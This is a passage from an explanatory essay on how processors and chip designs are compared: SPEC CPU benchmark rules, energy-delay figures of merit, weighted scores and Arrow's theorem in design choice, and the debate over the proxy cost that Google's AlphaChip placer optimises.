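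SPEC objected because customers could not expect their own programs to speed up in the same way. The benchmark did run that fast, and other people with the same compiler and machine could repeat the measurement, so in Douglas's terms the result still had procedural objectivity.

The rules for SPEC CPU 2026 forbid "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they don't reasonably apply to others. SPEC has two tests that it calls objective. A method is a benchmark special if, for example, it recognises a SPEC program by name or depends on information that could only have come from one. A method is acceptable if it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75 percent. When a method meets both tests or neither, the committee uses criteria that it calls subjective, such as whether the method is so specific that it would not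 "reasonably" help a real program.

The objective tests involve judgment too. SPEC could have required a gain of 1 or 5 percent, or gains on ten programs instead of one. As the rule stands, a method that made a benchmark 40 percent faster and one independent program 2 percent faster would meet the second test. SPEC also lets testers try many compiler settings and keep the ones that give the best score, although this too exploits knowledge of the benchmark.

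Whether a method is optimisation or cheating depends on the purpose of the score. SPEC wants its scores to reflect performance on customers' programs, and Intel's method made them less accurate for that purpose. The method would have been legitimate if buyers had only wanted to know how fast a machine could run SPEC's XML program. Once people agree on the purpose, they can test whether a method helps other programs, but they still have to decide how much help is enough.

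A larger suite makes such tricks less rewarding, which is one reason the committee increased the number of benchmarks from 43 to 52. In a suite of 14, doubling the speed of one program multiplies the score by the fourteenth root of 2, a gain of about 5 percent, which could still decide a close comparison between chips.

### Whether users can apply their own weights

Defenders of SPEC CPU can reply that nobody has to accept its weights. SPEC publishes the results that testers submit, including the times for individual programs, so a buyer can ignore the overall score and combine the times for programs that resemble her own work. Madhav and colleagues compare the benchmark to a tape measure, which people can use on whatever they like. SPEC itself says that no standard benchmark can replace a test of the buyer's own application.

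Individual results contain much more information than the score. In jia.je's unofficial run, *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 GCC 15*, an Intel desktop processor scored 5.14, the geometric mean of its ratios on the 14 integer programs. The ratios ranged from 3.93 for a program that checks code for errors to 8.45 for the chess engine. Using the harmonic or arithmetic mean instead would change the score only slightly, to 5.04 or 5.26. But the geometric mean of the two relevant ratios is 4.03 for someone who mainly uses the LLVM compiler and the code checker, and 7.48 for someone who mainly runs the chess engine and the Python interpreter.

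These figures compare one chip with the reference machine, so they don't show that different weights would change a ranking. If a rival chip is also strong at chess and weak at checking code, it may win or lose by the same margin for both users. ServeTheHome found in early tests that the 2026 programs, although mostly new, had not changed how current processors compare with one another. SPEC, however, describes the correlation between old and new scores on unnamed machines as "far from perfect". The evidence so far suggests that replacing one broad mix of programs with another has a modest effect on the overall ranking. A user with narrower needs has more reason to look at the results for individual programs.

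It is less clear how many people do this. Nematallah reports that most of the work presented in 2023 at MICRO, a conference on processor design, did not state which average it used. If specialists leave that out, few buyers are likely to calculate their own weighted averages.

Readers also can't reweight the results to include work that the committee left out. Somebody who wants to run language models on an ordinary processor can't give llama.cpp a larger weight, because the published results don't include a time for it. She can run it herself on machines she has access to, but she loses the main advantage of a standard benchmark, which is that other people have already tested hundreds of machines. The suites include some artificial intelligence programs, such as one for neural translation, but their results may be a poor guide to how a machine would run llama.cpp.

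The choice of programs also influences which chips companies build. Jason Lowe-Power, a computer architecture researcher quoted in SPEC's announcement, says that thousands of people who use gem5, a tool for designing new processors, can test their ideas on SPEC's programs. Suppose a change to a processor would make language models run twice as fast but slow every program in a suite by 1 percent. A team that designed by the suite's score would reject the change, because the score would fall by 1 percent. People who wanted to run language models on that processor would then need more machines or more time, and some might give up because it was too expensive.

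Madhav and colleagues are aware of this influence and say that the committee deliberately favours software in everyday use, so that ordinary users also benefit when companies optimise their hardware for the benchmark. That policy serves established kinds of work better than new ones. Silber-Chaussumier calls benchmarking "always a catch-up game", and nine years passed between the last two versions of SPEC CPU. A buyer can reweight the published results to find the best existing chip for her work, but her choice is still limited to the chips that companies decided to build.

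## How power, performance and area are traded against each other

Run times are all measured in seconds, but to rank whole chip designs, someone has to combine watts, seconds and square millimetres, and no physical law determines how much of one is worth a given amount of another. Engineers can postpone this problem for a while by first rejecting the many designs that are worse than some rival in power, performance and area.

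### Dominated designs

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure considered and better on at least one. An engineer can discard the dominated design without deciding how to weigh power against performance or area. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto frontier.

Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, explain how to find the frontier for a chip that does the same kind of work many times in parallel. Two copies of a circuit do twice the work with twice the power and twice the area, so they divide both power and area by the rate of work. This gives the energy each design uses per operation and the area it needs per unit of speed. They plotted these two numbers for many versions of a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, varying the voltage,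 the gate sizes and the cell library. Most versions were strictly worse than some other version, so measurement alone is enough to rule them out.

Sometimes a new technique improves two measures at once. In *PROBE3.0*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2023) simulated chips with their power supply on the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Combined with power rails buried in the silicon, this design reduced power by up to 8 percent and area by up to 24 percent. These figures are for a predicted 3-nanometre process, since university researchers have little access to real ones. An engineer who believes the figures can prefer the new wiring without deciding how much power matters relative to area, unless she also considers manufacturing cost.

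Whether one design dominates another still depends on decisions such as what counts as an "operation." The term has to mean the same thing for every design, and Pedram and colleagues warn against counting arithmetic operations when the designs use different methods. For example, a program that solves equations can either skip the zeros in its data or process them. Processing them uses less energy per arithmetic operation but takes many more operations, so this method can look more efficient even though it uses more energy in total.

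People also have to agree on whether a higher or lower value is better for each measure. A smaller chip is normally better, but a company that wants to export an AI chip from the United States may prefer a larger one, because the extra area lowers its performance density. Adding a measure can also change the comparison. A design that is slower and uses more power than its rival is no longer dominated once people count a measure on which it does better, such as the carbon emitted in making it.

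### One job, four designs

Suppose four designs with the same area can do the same job. Delay is the time the job takes, and energy is power times delay.

| | Delay | Power | Energy | Energy × delay | Energy × delay² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 s | 20 W | 20 J | 20 | 20 |
| B | 1.5 s | 8 W | 12 J | 18 | 27 |
| C | 2.5 s | 3.6 W | 9 J | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| D | 1.6 s | 9 W | 14.4 J | 23.0 | 36.9 |

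C uses the least energy, B has the lowest energy × delay, and A has the lowest energy × delay². D never ranks first, because B is faster and uses less power and energy.

Engineers call a number that combines several measures a figure of merit. The figures of merit in the table all have the form

score = E × Dⁿ

where E is energy, D is delay and a lower score is better. The exponent n is the weight given to speed. With n = 2, an engineer would accept about 2 percent more energy to make the job 1 percent faster. With n = 0, speed doesn't count at all.

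B and C have equal scores when 12 × 1.5ⁿ = 9 × 2.5ⁿ. Solving for n gives log(12/9) / log(2.5/1.5), or about 0.56. The same calculation for A and B gives about 1.26. C therefore has the best score when the exponent is below 0.56, B when it is between 0.56 and 1.26, and A when it is above 1.26.

An engineer who prefers an exponent of 0.7 and one who prefers 1.2 disagree about how much speed matters, but both would choose B. Engineers who prefer 1 and 2, both common choices, would build different chips. The exponent determines which of A, B and C is best, but B beats D at any exponent of zero or more.

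The conclusion that B dominates D depends on accurate measurements. D draws 9 watts and B draws 8. A reduction of 10.9 percent, which the TSUBAME-KFC team got from its choice of measurement interval, would bring D down to 8.02 watts. B would still be faster, but with a slightly larger error in the timing as well, nobody could be sure that it dominates D.

### Sums, products and limits

Another way to choose a design is to add the measures, each multiplied by a weight. If w is the number of joules more that someone would accept using to save one second, the score is E + w × D. C has the lowest score if w is below 3, B if it is between 3 and 16, and A if it is above 16.

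A weighted sum depends on the units, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody fixes them. With w = 1, energy in joules and delay in seconds, C wins. If the engineer enters the delay in milliseconds and keeps the weight at 1, A wins by a huge margin, although she may believe she has treated energy and speed equally both times.

Converting the measures to points doesn't remove the problem. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) gives an example in which a team compares three concepts on four criteria and adds up weighted points. One concept wins when the team scores them on a five-point scale, and another wins when it ranks them from one to three, though nothing else has changed.

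A product such as E × Dⁿ ranks designs the same way in any units, because switching from seconds to milliseconds multiplies every design's score by the same factor. But choosing between adding and multiplying is also a value judgment. In a weighted sum, each second saved counts equally, whether the job takes two seconds or two hours, while in a product, equal percentage savings count equally. According to *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*, engineers who write down such formulas use these two forms almost exclusively, although the underlying theory allows many others.

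A team can also set a limit on one measure and optimise another. With a limit of 10 watts, the fastest of the four designs is B. With a limit of 7.9 watts, B is over by a tenth of a watt, so the fastest allowed design is C, which takes a second longer to do the job.

Limits also imply a value for time, although they seem to involve less judgment than weights because nobody has to decide what a second is worth. A team that sets a limit of 10 watts rejects A, which would save half a second but use another 12 watts. It also builds B rather than C, using 4.4 more watts to save one second. The team is acting as if a second were worth at least 4.4 watts but no more than 24.

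When an engineer can adjust a chip continuously, a power limit implies exactly how much speed the chip loses for each additional watt saved. Suppose clock speed is proportional to voltage, so that switching power rises with the cube of clock speed. If a chip runs at 3 gigahertz on 60 watts, saving one more watt slows it by about 17 MHz. With a limit of 15 watts, the same chip runs at 1.89 gigahertz, and saving the last watt slows it by about 42 MHz. Whoever lowers the limit from 60 watts to 15 accepts, knowingly or not, losing about two and a half times as much speed for the last watt saved.

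Pedram and colleagues give an example in which a chip may cover at most 2 square centimetres and draw at most 60 watts, which is 0.3 watts per square millimetre. The fastest chip within both limits uses the design on the frontier with exactly that power per unit of area. They also use the slope of the frontier to measure how much energy one more unit of area saves. If the last square millimetre saves more energy in the memory than in the arithmetic circuits, the designer should move area to the memory until the two savings are equal. These calculations take the limits on area and power as given. A power limit can itself result from a design choice, such as the choice of a case without a fan, which can only get rid of so much heat.

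A limit can also select designs that no weights would. Suppose a team has A, C and a new design that takes 1.5 seconds and uses 17 joules. Neither A nor C dominates the new design. In a weighted sum, it beats A only if a second is worth less than 6 joules, and it beats C only if a second is worth more than 8, so no weight makes it the best of the three. A customer with a deadline of 1.5 seconds would still choose it over A and C because it meets the deadline with less energy than A. Choosing to combine the measures in a weighted sum can therefore exclude a design before anyone has chosen the weights.

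### An exponent taken from physics

The strongest candidate for a value-free exponent is 2. The argument for it starts with voltage, which people can change after a chip is built. A single design can therefore run at many combinations of energy and delay, and a figure of merit that changes with the voltage partly measures the setting rather than the design.

To a first approximation, switching energy is proportional to V² and delay to 1/V. Multiplying the energy by the square of the delay cancels the voltage:

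E × D² ∝ V² × (1/V)² = 1

Martin, Nyström and Penzes proved in *ET²* that, under assumptions of this kind, a design with the best energy × delay² is also the best in energy and delay.

The four designs show why this is attractive. A's energy × delay² is 20. Lowering its voltage by a third makes the job take 1.5 seconds and use 20 / 1.5², or 8.9 joules. B needs 12 joules to do the job in that time. If B's voltage is raised so that it finishes in 1 second, it uses 27 joules, compared with A's 20. A is better than B at either speed, but the table didn't show this because it listed each design at only one voltage. Even an engineer who cares mainly about energy should prefer A, so the exponent of 2 doesn't reflect a preference for speed.

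Energy × delay, however, is proportional to the voltage, so a seller can improve the score by lowering the voltage. At the lower setting, A's score would fall from 20 to 13.3, which is better than B's 18, without any change to the circuit.

The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but real chips depart from them. For example, a chip's voltage can only be lowered so far. To match C's 2.5 seconds, A would have to run at 40 percent of its original voltage, but Basilisk worked only down to 73 percent of its nominal voltage. With that limit, A could get down to 10.8 joules at 1.36 seconds. This still beats B, but not C's 9 joules, so an owner who needed the lowest possible energy would have a reason to choose C.

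Delay doesn't follow 1/V exactly either. Basilisk gained 65 percent in clock speed from 37 percent more voltage, which lowered its switching energy × delay² by about 31 percent, so the higher voltage would have scored better on this measure. In other chips, extra voltage gains less speed than the rule predicts, because the charge carriers in a transistor stop moving faster at strong electric fields (velocity saturation). Martin and colleagues explicitly exclude velocity saturation.

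Leakage adds to the energy a job uses for as long as the job runs. Lin and Banerjee (2008), in *A Design-Specific and Thermally-Aware Methodology for Trading-Off Power and Performance*, point out that leakage grows exponentially with temperature and that the extra leakage heats the chip further. The best voltage therefore depends on the cooling, which the formula with V² and 1/V leaves out.

Zyuban and Strenski (2003), in *Power Performance Tradeoffs in Design for SoCs*, report that raising the voltage typically takes 2 percent more energy for 1 percent more speed, which matches an exponent of 2. They put the full range at 0.5 percent to more than 3. As the exponent rises through that range, the design that scores best among the four changes from C to B to A. An engineer can measure the exponent for her own circuits, but it changes with the voltage, so she first needs a rough idea of how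 fast the chip will run.

Even where an exponent of 2 is exactly right, someone still has to choose how fast to run the chip. Chip A has the same energy × delay² at 1 second and 20 joules as at 1.5 seconds and 8.9 joules, but the owner of a phone or a trading computer would not consider these settings equally good. Lin and Banerjee cite a finding by Hofstee that no single metric is best for all designs, because the best one depends on the speed a team wants.

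Other exponents can hide differences in the same way. The Green Software Foundation gives an example of two program optimisations with the same energy × delay, where one mainly saves time and the other mainly saves energy. Roberts, Wright and colleagues (2017) argue in *Metrics for Energy-Aware Software Optimisation* that the whole family of energy-delay products is unsuitable for tuning software. Hardware engineers developed these measures, and a programmer who uses one also adopts the weight it gives to speed.

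### Hardware intensity

Besides raising the voltage, an engineer can trade energy for speed by using larger transistors or rearranging the logic so that more of it works in parallel. Zyuban and Strenski, who worked at IBM, define a circuit's hardware intensity as the percentage increase in energy needed to make it 1 percent faster through such changes at a fixed voltage.

An engineer can find wasted energy by comparing this rate with the energy needed to gain speed by raising the voltage. Suppose a circuit's hardware intensity is 4, and gaining 1 percent in speed through voltage takes 2 percent more energy. The engineer can relax the circuit until it is 1 percent slower, which saves 4 percent of the energy, and then raise the voltage to recover the speed, which uses 2 percent more. The chip is as fast as before and uses about 2 percent less energy. If the hardware intensity is 0.5, she should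 do the reverse, speeding up the circuit and lowering the voltage. Once the two rates are equal, neither trade saves energy. The same reasoning applies to larger changes to the processor, such as dividing its work into more pipeline stages.

None of these steps requires a value judgment, since each one gives the same speed for less energy. But the rates can be equal at 1 percent or at 3 percent. A team that stops at 3 percent gets a faster chip that uses more power, and the method doesn't determine where to stop.

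Designers had long made this choice through a figure of merit that divides a power of the processor's speed by its power consumption:

MIPS^γ / watts

The metric MIPS^γ/W divides a processor's speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) with exponent γ, by its power in watts. Zyuban and Strenski note that designers set γ anywhere from 0 to 3, depending on the class of processor, and show that it equals the hardware intensity plus 1. For a fixed amount of work, γ = 1 ranks processors by energy, γ = 2 by energy × delay and γ = 3 by energy × delay². Choosing a processor's class therefore also means choosing how much weight to give its speed relative to its energy use.

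Changing the power budget late in a design can reduce performance. In one example, a team plans a processor for a power budget of 2.2 (in relative units) and then learns that only 1.2 is available. It is too late to change the overall structure, so the team lowers the voltage. The result is almost 15 percent slower than a processor designed for 1.2 from the start. One processor design can also be faster than another at high power but slower at low power. A ranking made for one budget may therefore be wrong for another, even if every measurement is correct.

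Two engineers who agree on the exponent can still reach different answers if their predictions differ. Zyuban and Strenski consider adding a bypass, a shortcut that passes a result straight to the next instruction. The extra wires use more energy and slow down two stages of the processor. Using MIPS³ per watt, an engineer who assumes that her colleagues can recover all the lost clock speed without using more energy would add the bypass if it raised the work done per cycle by 0.25 percent. An engineer who assumes that they can recover none of it would require a 20 percent gain. With a proper estimate of the energy needed to retune the circuits, the threshold is 2.7 percent. The 80-fold disagreement is about what circuit designers can do, so it should be settled with better information rather than by changing the exponent.

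### Electricity prices as weights

A company might use market prices instead of choosing weights. Drawing one watt continuously for five years uses 43.8 kilowatt-hours, which cost $4.38 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Area also has a price. Pedram and colleagues note that designers can use the frontier to minimise the total cost of ownership, which is the price of a machine plus the cost of running it.

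Suppose that each of the designs A, B and C goes into a machine that costs $100 and works without a break for five years. The cost of a million jobs, including electricity, is:

| Electricity price per kWh | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.19 | $1.28 | $1.84 |
| $0.30 | $2.30 | $1.95 | $2.34 |

Design A is the cheapest where electricity costs $0.10, and design B is the cheapest where it costs $0.30. Total cost is a weighted sum of energy and time. The local electricity price sets the weight on energy, and the machine's price sets the weight on time, because a slower machine spreads its purchase price over fewer jobs. A company that sells the same chip in both places has to decide which customers to design for.

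Prices work well for a data centre whose owner pays all the bills and wants only to minimise them, but much less well for a phone. A phone with a 15 watt-hour battery, charged fully every day, uses about 5.5 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs 55 cents at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Its owner cares about power consumption because the battery may run out in the afternoon, and the electricity price doesn't reflect that.

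An electricity price may also leave out harm to people outside the sale, such as those who breathe smoke from a nearby power station. A government can correct for this with a tax, but someone then has to decide how much the harm counts. Using the uncorrected market price is also a decision, because it counts that harm as zero.

Supercomputer centres have considered total cost since the early 2000s. *Towards Efficient Supercomputing*, by Hsu, Kuehn and Poole, reports that the centres never agreed on a metric that covers time, energy and space and also allows a fair comparison. The paper proposes keeping several numbers separate, so a buyer still has to weight them before ordering a machine.

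### Criteria as voters

Voting seems to avoid the need for weights and prices. Each criterion gives a ranking of the designs, like a voter's ranking of candidates, and a voting rule combines these into an overall ranking, so nobody has to compare watts with seconds.

With only energy and delay as voters, a majority vote achieves nothing for A, B and C. A beats B on delay and B beats A on energy, and every other pair is tied in the same way. Adding area breaks the ties but can produce something worse. Suppose that three other designs have these figures:

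| | Clock speed | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 GHz | 9 W | 20 mm² |
| Y | 2.5 GHz | 5 W | 30 mm² |
| Z | 2.0 GHz | 7 W | 10 mm² |

A team comparing designs X, Y and Z on speed, power and area may find that X beats Y on speed and area, Y beats Z on speed and power, and Z beats X on power and area. Whichever design the team chooses, another beats it on two of the three criteria.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that better voting rules can't remove this kind of trouble entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he imposed. Applied to designs and criteria, they are:

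- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every criterion puts one design ahead of another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always settles the order regardless of the others.
- The order of any two designs depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

No rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions when there are at least two criteria and at least three designs. Arrow called these conditions "value judgments", so a team that turns to voting to avoid such judgments would still have to make some to decide what makes a voting rule acceptable.

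Engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether Arrow's theorem applies to their work. Hazelrigg claimed in 1996 that it is very important to design. He criticised popular methods that try to satisfy customers as a whole, arguing that a group of customers has no overall satisfaction for a designer to maximise. His case is close to Arrow's original subject because the voters, here the customers, are people.

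In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, Scott and Antonsson (1999) replied that the theorem applies only indirectly, since design decisions combine engineering criteria even when many people take part. They argued that preferences on these criteria are far more orderly than voters' preferences, because for nearly every criterion less is better, more is better, or closest to a target is best. Such preferences have a single peak. Majority voting avoids cycles if all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, as when they judge candidates only by how far left or right they stand.

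The weak point is the assumption that the criteria arrange the designs along the same line. Lower power is always better and so is higher speed, but these criteria can put the designs in different orders. X, Y and Z form a cycle even though each of the three criteria ranks them consistently. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, makes the same objection with four designs compared by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Some of those designs also form a cycle.

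Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies fully to both a team of engineers and a single engineer with several criteria, because the two problems have the same structure. He acknowledged that voters normally count equally, while criteria rarely do. Gaertner suggests that a team could handle this by counting an important criterion more than once, but giving speed two votes and area one means choosing weights again.

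Some engineers would rather give up one of Arrow's conditions. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* (2002), Dym, Wood and Scott defend the Borda count, which gives a design one point for each rival it beats on each criterion. The Borda count violates the condition that the order of two designs should depend only on how those two compare on each criterion. They concede that this violation is serious in theory but doubt that it does much harm in practice.

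The four designs from the first example suggest that adding a design nobody should build can change which design wins. When a team compares A, B and C on delay and energy, each gets 2 points. If somebody adds D, which nobody should build, B wins with 4 points, while A and C get 3 each and D gets 2. An engineer who wanted B to win could therefore add D to the list.

Widely used methods have similar faults. In Pugh's method of controlled convergence, engineers mark each concept as better than, worse than or equal to a reference design on each criterion. *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory* examined all possible rankings for various numbers of concepts and criteria. In about a third of cases for a typical application, the method picked the wrong concept or its pick depended on the arbitrary choice of reference design. This is a share of possible rankings, and the share among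 real projects may differ. Pugh also warned engineers not to add up the marks.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that some of the debate comes from confusing the combination of people's preferences with the combination of a design's performance on several criteria. Hazelrigg was writing about preferences, and Scott and Antonsson mainly about performance. Jacobs and colleagues restated Arrow's conditions in terms of performance and concluded that his impossibility result still holds, even for measurements with a true zero, such as watts and seconds, where one value can be twice another.

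That last claim is too strong, however, for quantities that are always positive. The product E × Dⁿ, with n above zero, gives every design a score, so it can't produce a cycle. A design that is better on both measures always ranks ahead, neither measure decides the order alone, and the comparison of two designs doesn't depend on a third. Changing the units doesn't change the order either. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the product, because the theorem concerns rankings and the product also uses the amounts. The claim by Jacobs and colleagues is better supported for early concepts, whose scores are often judgments rather than measurements. For a chip with measured power and speed, the impossibility result doesn't apply, but the conditions don't determine n. Exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 all satisfy them, and they select C, B and A respectively.

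## The score that an automated design tool optimises

An engineer comparing designs A, B and C can look at the winner and reconsider the exponent. A program that searches hundreds of thousands of layouts needs a score before it starts, and no person sees most of the layouts it rejects. Somebody therefore has to settle the trade-offs in advance, in a form that a computer can calculate quickly. Google's program for placing the parts of a chip is a useful example of what can go wrong at this step, because outside researchers have tested both its score and the layouts that score best.

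### How Google's placer works

A chip contains small logic cells and large ready-made blocks called macros, many of which are memories. Experts can spend weeks deciding where to put the macros. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) gave this job to a program that learns by trial and error. The program tries a layout, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that layouts with higher rewards become more likely.

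The program divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the small cells into a few thousand clusters. It then places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest, each at the centre of a grid cell. After the last macro, a simpler method positions the clusters by treating the connections as springs. The program then receives a reward equal to the negative of a cost that depends on the layout. The reward after every earlier macro is zero. The program repeats this process from an empty chip many thousands of times.

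Mirhoseini and colleagues call the output of a commercial design tool the "true reward". Such a tool takes many hours to evaluate one layout, and the program needs hundreds of thousands of examples. They therefore replaced power, performance and area with proxy metrics, cheap early measures that stand in for the result they wanted. The main one is wirelength. For each connection, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the end points and adds its width and height, counted in grid cells:

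half-perimeter = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

A connection between the grid cells (2, 3), (5, 9) and (8, 4) counts as 7 + 7, or 14. Shorter wires generally use less power and delay signals less, so it is sensible to reduce the total. But the formula doesn't account for how much delay each signal can tolerate. Moving a macro might shorten a thousand wires whose signals already arrived early enough and lengthen one wire on the slowest path. The total would fall, but the chip would have to run at a slower clock speed.

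The second proxy is congestion, which measures how much of the available wiring space the connections would use in the most crowded tenth of the grid. In 2020 the program also had a fixed limit on density, which is how tightly the parts are packed. Google released code for the method in 2022 under the name Circuit Training, and later named the method AlphaChip. In the released code, density is part of the score, so the program can accept tighter packing in return for shorter wires.

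Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the method with this formula:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The default weight for density was 1.0. Cheng and colleagues halved it on the advice of Google engineers, citing a personal communication. Mirhoseini and colleagues had presented adjustable weights as an advantage because a team could set them to suit a block with tight timing or a limited power supply. But none of the score's three terms measures power or timing, so a team that wants lower power has to guess which weight to change.

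### The best score and the latest signals

One of Cheng and colleagues' test circuits was BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores and 220 macros, designed for a 45-nanometre process with a target clock period of 1.3 ns. They obtained macro positions from several programs and from human experts. For each layout, a commercial Cadence tool then placed the small cells, routed the wires and reported the final figures.

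The comparison included simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. It also keeps some that worsen the score, but less often as the run goes on. Cheng and colleagues did 80 runs in parallel and periodically replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Total negative slack | Worst negative slack | Power | Cell area |
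|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | −3,012.8 ns | −230 ps | 4,512 mW | 1.939 mm² |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | −1,486.5 ns | −230 ps | 4,569 mW | 1.944 mm² |
| Cadence's own placer | 1.024 | −356.2 ns | −144 ps | 4,429 mW | 1.916 mm² |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | −1,203.4 ns | −205 ps | 4,822 mW | 1.990 mm² |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | −868.0 ns | −191 ps | 4,485 mW | 1.931 mm² |
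| Human experts | 1.263 | −321.9 ns | −97 ps | 4,470 mW | 1.920 mm² |

Simulated annealing has the best proxy cost of the six and the worst total negative slack. The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best slack, and it also uses less power and area than the annealed one.

Wirelength has the largest weight in the score, 1.0, but makes up only about 6 percent of the annealed layout's total because its value is 0.054, compared with 0.711 for density and 0.936 for congestion. Cutting wirelength by a tenth would improve the score by 0.6 percent, while cutting congestion by a tenth would improve it by more than 5 percent. The scaling of each term acts as a second weight that isn't visible in the formula. Wirelength would need a weight of nearly 9 to count as much as congestion in this layout.

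No set of positive weights could have put the human layout first, though. Its wirelength term is the same as the annealed layout's, 0.054, and its density and congestion are both higher, and therefore worse. The three proxies don't measure whatever made the human layout better. Restoring Google's default weight for density would change little either. Among these six layouts, it would only swap the ranks of Cadence's placer and the version of AlphaChip trained from scratch, although a program that searched with that weight might have found different layouts.

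Congestion also shows that a proxy can mislead even when it measures something real. Lower congestion keeps reducing the proxy cost even after the wires fit, when extra room may bring no benefit. On the larger circuits in a 7-nanometre process, AlphaChip's layouts had lower congestion costs than the human ones, but the tool completed the wiring about equally well for both.

The mismatch is sometimes smaller. When Cheng and colleagues laid out BlackParrot in the 7-nanometre process, annealing again had the best proxy cost, and its total negative slack of −425 ns was close to the human layout's −357 ns.

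### How well the proxies predict

To test the proxy cost more generally, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts of another processor, Ariane, by proxy cost and by each final measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with proxy cost was 0.40 for the length of the finished wires, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. If there are no ties, 0.09 means that the layout with the better proxy cost also has the better slack in about 55 of every 100 pairs, barely more than the 50 expected by chance.

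All 30 layouts had fairly low proxy costs, so the score may still help tell a decent layout from a terrible one. But a program that has been running for hours is choosing among decent layouts.

Slack also varies a good deal by chance. In nine runs of Google's method on Ariane, the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 ns. Three of those runs started from the same random seed and still gave −164, −228 and −355 ns. Such a program lacks even procedural objectivity, because two people who follow the same steps can get different chips. The BlackParrot table has only one layout per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

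Other placers have the same problem with proxies. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChiPBench, a test built from 20 circuits. It ran six AI placers, then used OpenROAD, a set of open-source design tools, to complete the design from each layout and measure its final power, area and timing. The figures below compare each placer's macro layouts with those of OpenROAD's default placer, which is set to 1. Lower is better in both columns.

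| Placer | Final wirelength | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 0.950 | 1.540 |
| ChiPFormer | 1.024 | 1.355 |
| DREAMPlace | 1.059 | 1.025 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.097 | 1.311 |
| WireMask-EA | 1.099 | 0.995 |
| MaskPlace | 1.148 | 0.978 |

Wang and colleagues found that the half-perimeter estimate predicts the length of the finished wires very well. But wirelength is a poor predictor of timing. AutoDMP, the only method to shorten the wires, had the worst slack, while MaskPlace had the longest wires and the best slack.

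On one version of Ariane, AutoDMP's wires were 17 percent shorter than the default placer's, and the layout used about 2.5 percent less power and slightly less area. But its total negative slack was more than three times as large. During timing repair, the tools added fewer buffers, which are extra cells that strengthen a signal. Leaving out buffers saves power and area, but some signals then arrive later.

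### A poor proxy and a contested goal

Whether proxy cost predicts slack is an empirical question. Anyone with the tools can test this by laying out more circuits, and a team that finds a weak correlation can look for a better proxy. Engineers should agree on the answer even if they want completely different chips. Cheng and colleagues use this kind of empirical evidence to support their claim of a "fundamental misalignment" between Google's optimisation target and the ultimate design objectives.

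A tool that could perfectly calculate the final power, timing and area of any layout in a millisecond would remove the need for a proxy. The design program would still need a rule for choosing between layouts, which the tool wouldn't provide.

The BlackParrot results show both problems. The human layout beats four of the others on power, area and both measures of slack, so an engineer can reject those four without weighing one metric against another. The annealed layout is among them, and choosing it for its proxy cost would be a mistake. Cadence's layout, by contrast, uses 41 milliwatts less power than the human layout and slightly less area, but its slowest path takes longer. Based on the worst slack, it could run at about 693 MHz and the human layout at about 716. A buyer has to decide whether a 3 percent faster clock is worth 1 percent more power, and testing more circuits won't settle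 that.

Engineers can improve a proxy on their own, but to set the goal they need to know what the chip's users want. Problems with the proxy and problems with the goal are also easy to confuse. If a placer produces slow chips, its makers may have decided that speed matters less than power, or they may have wanted speed and chosen a proxy that doesn't predict it, and the chips look the same either way.

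### The argument over AlphaChip

Google's team claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that its method produced layouts within six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures. Researchers at Google claimed in a 2022 study that properly implemented annealing did better. Cheng, Kahng and their co-authors reached similar conclusions in a 2023 conference paper.

Three of the Google authors, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, replied in 2024 with *That Chip Has Sailed*. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the three objected that the critics had not trained the program on other chips beforehand, had used far too little computing power, and had stopped before the training was complete. They also objected to the lack of peer review and to the older manufacturing processes in the critics' tests, since Google uses the method for its most advanced chips.

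These were reasonable objections, because running a learning program without its training is a poor test of the method. In the updated assessment, which a journal accepted in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024. They ran 256 data-collection jobs instead of 26, doubled the number of training rounds and added circuits in 7-nanometre processes. Human experts still got better final results in five of six comparisons on the larger circuits.

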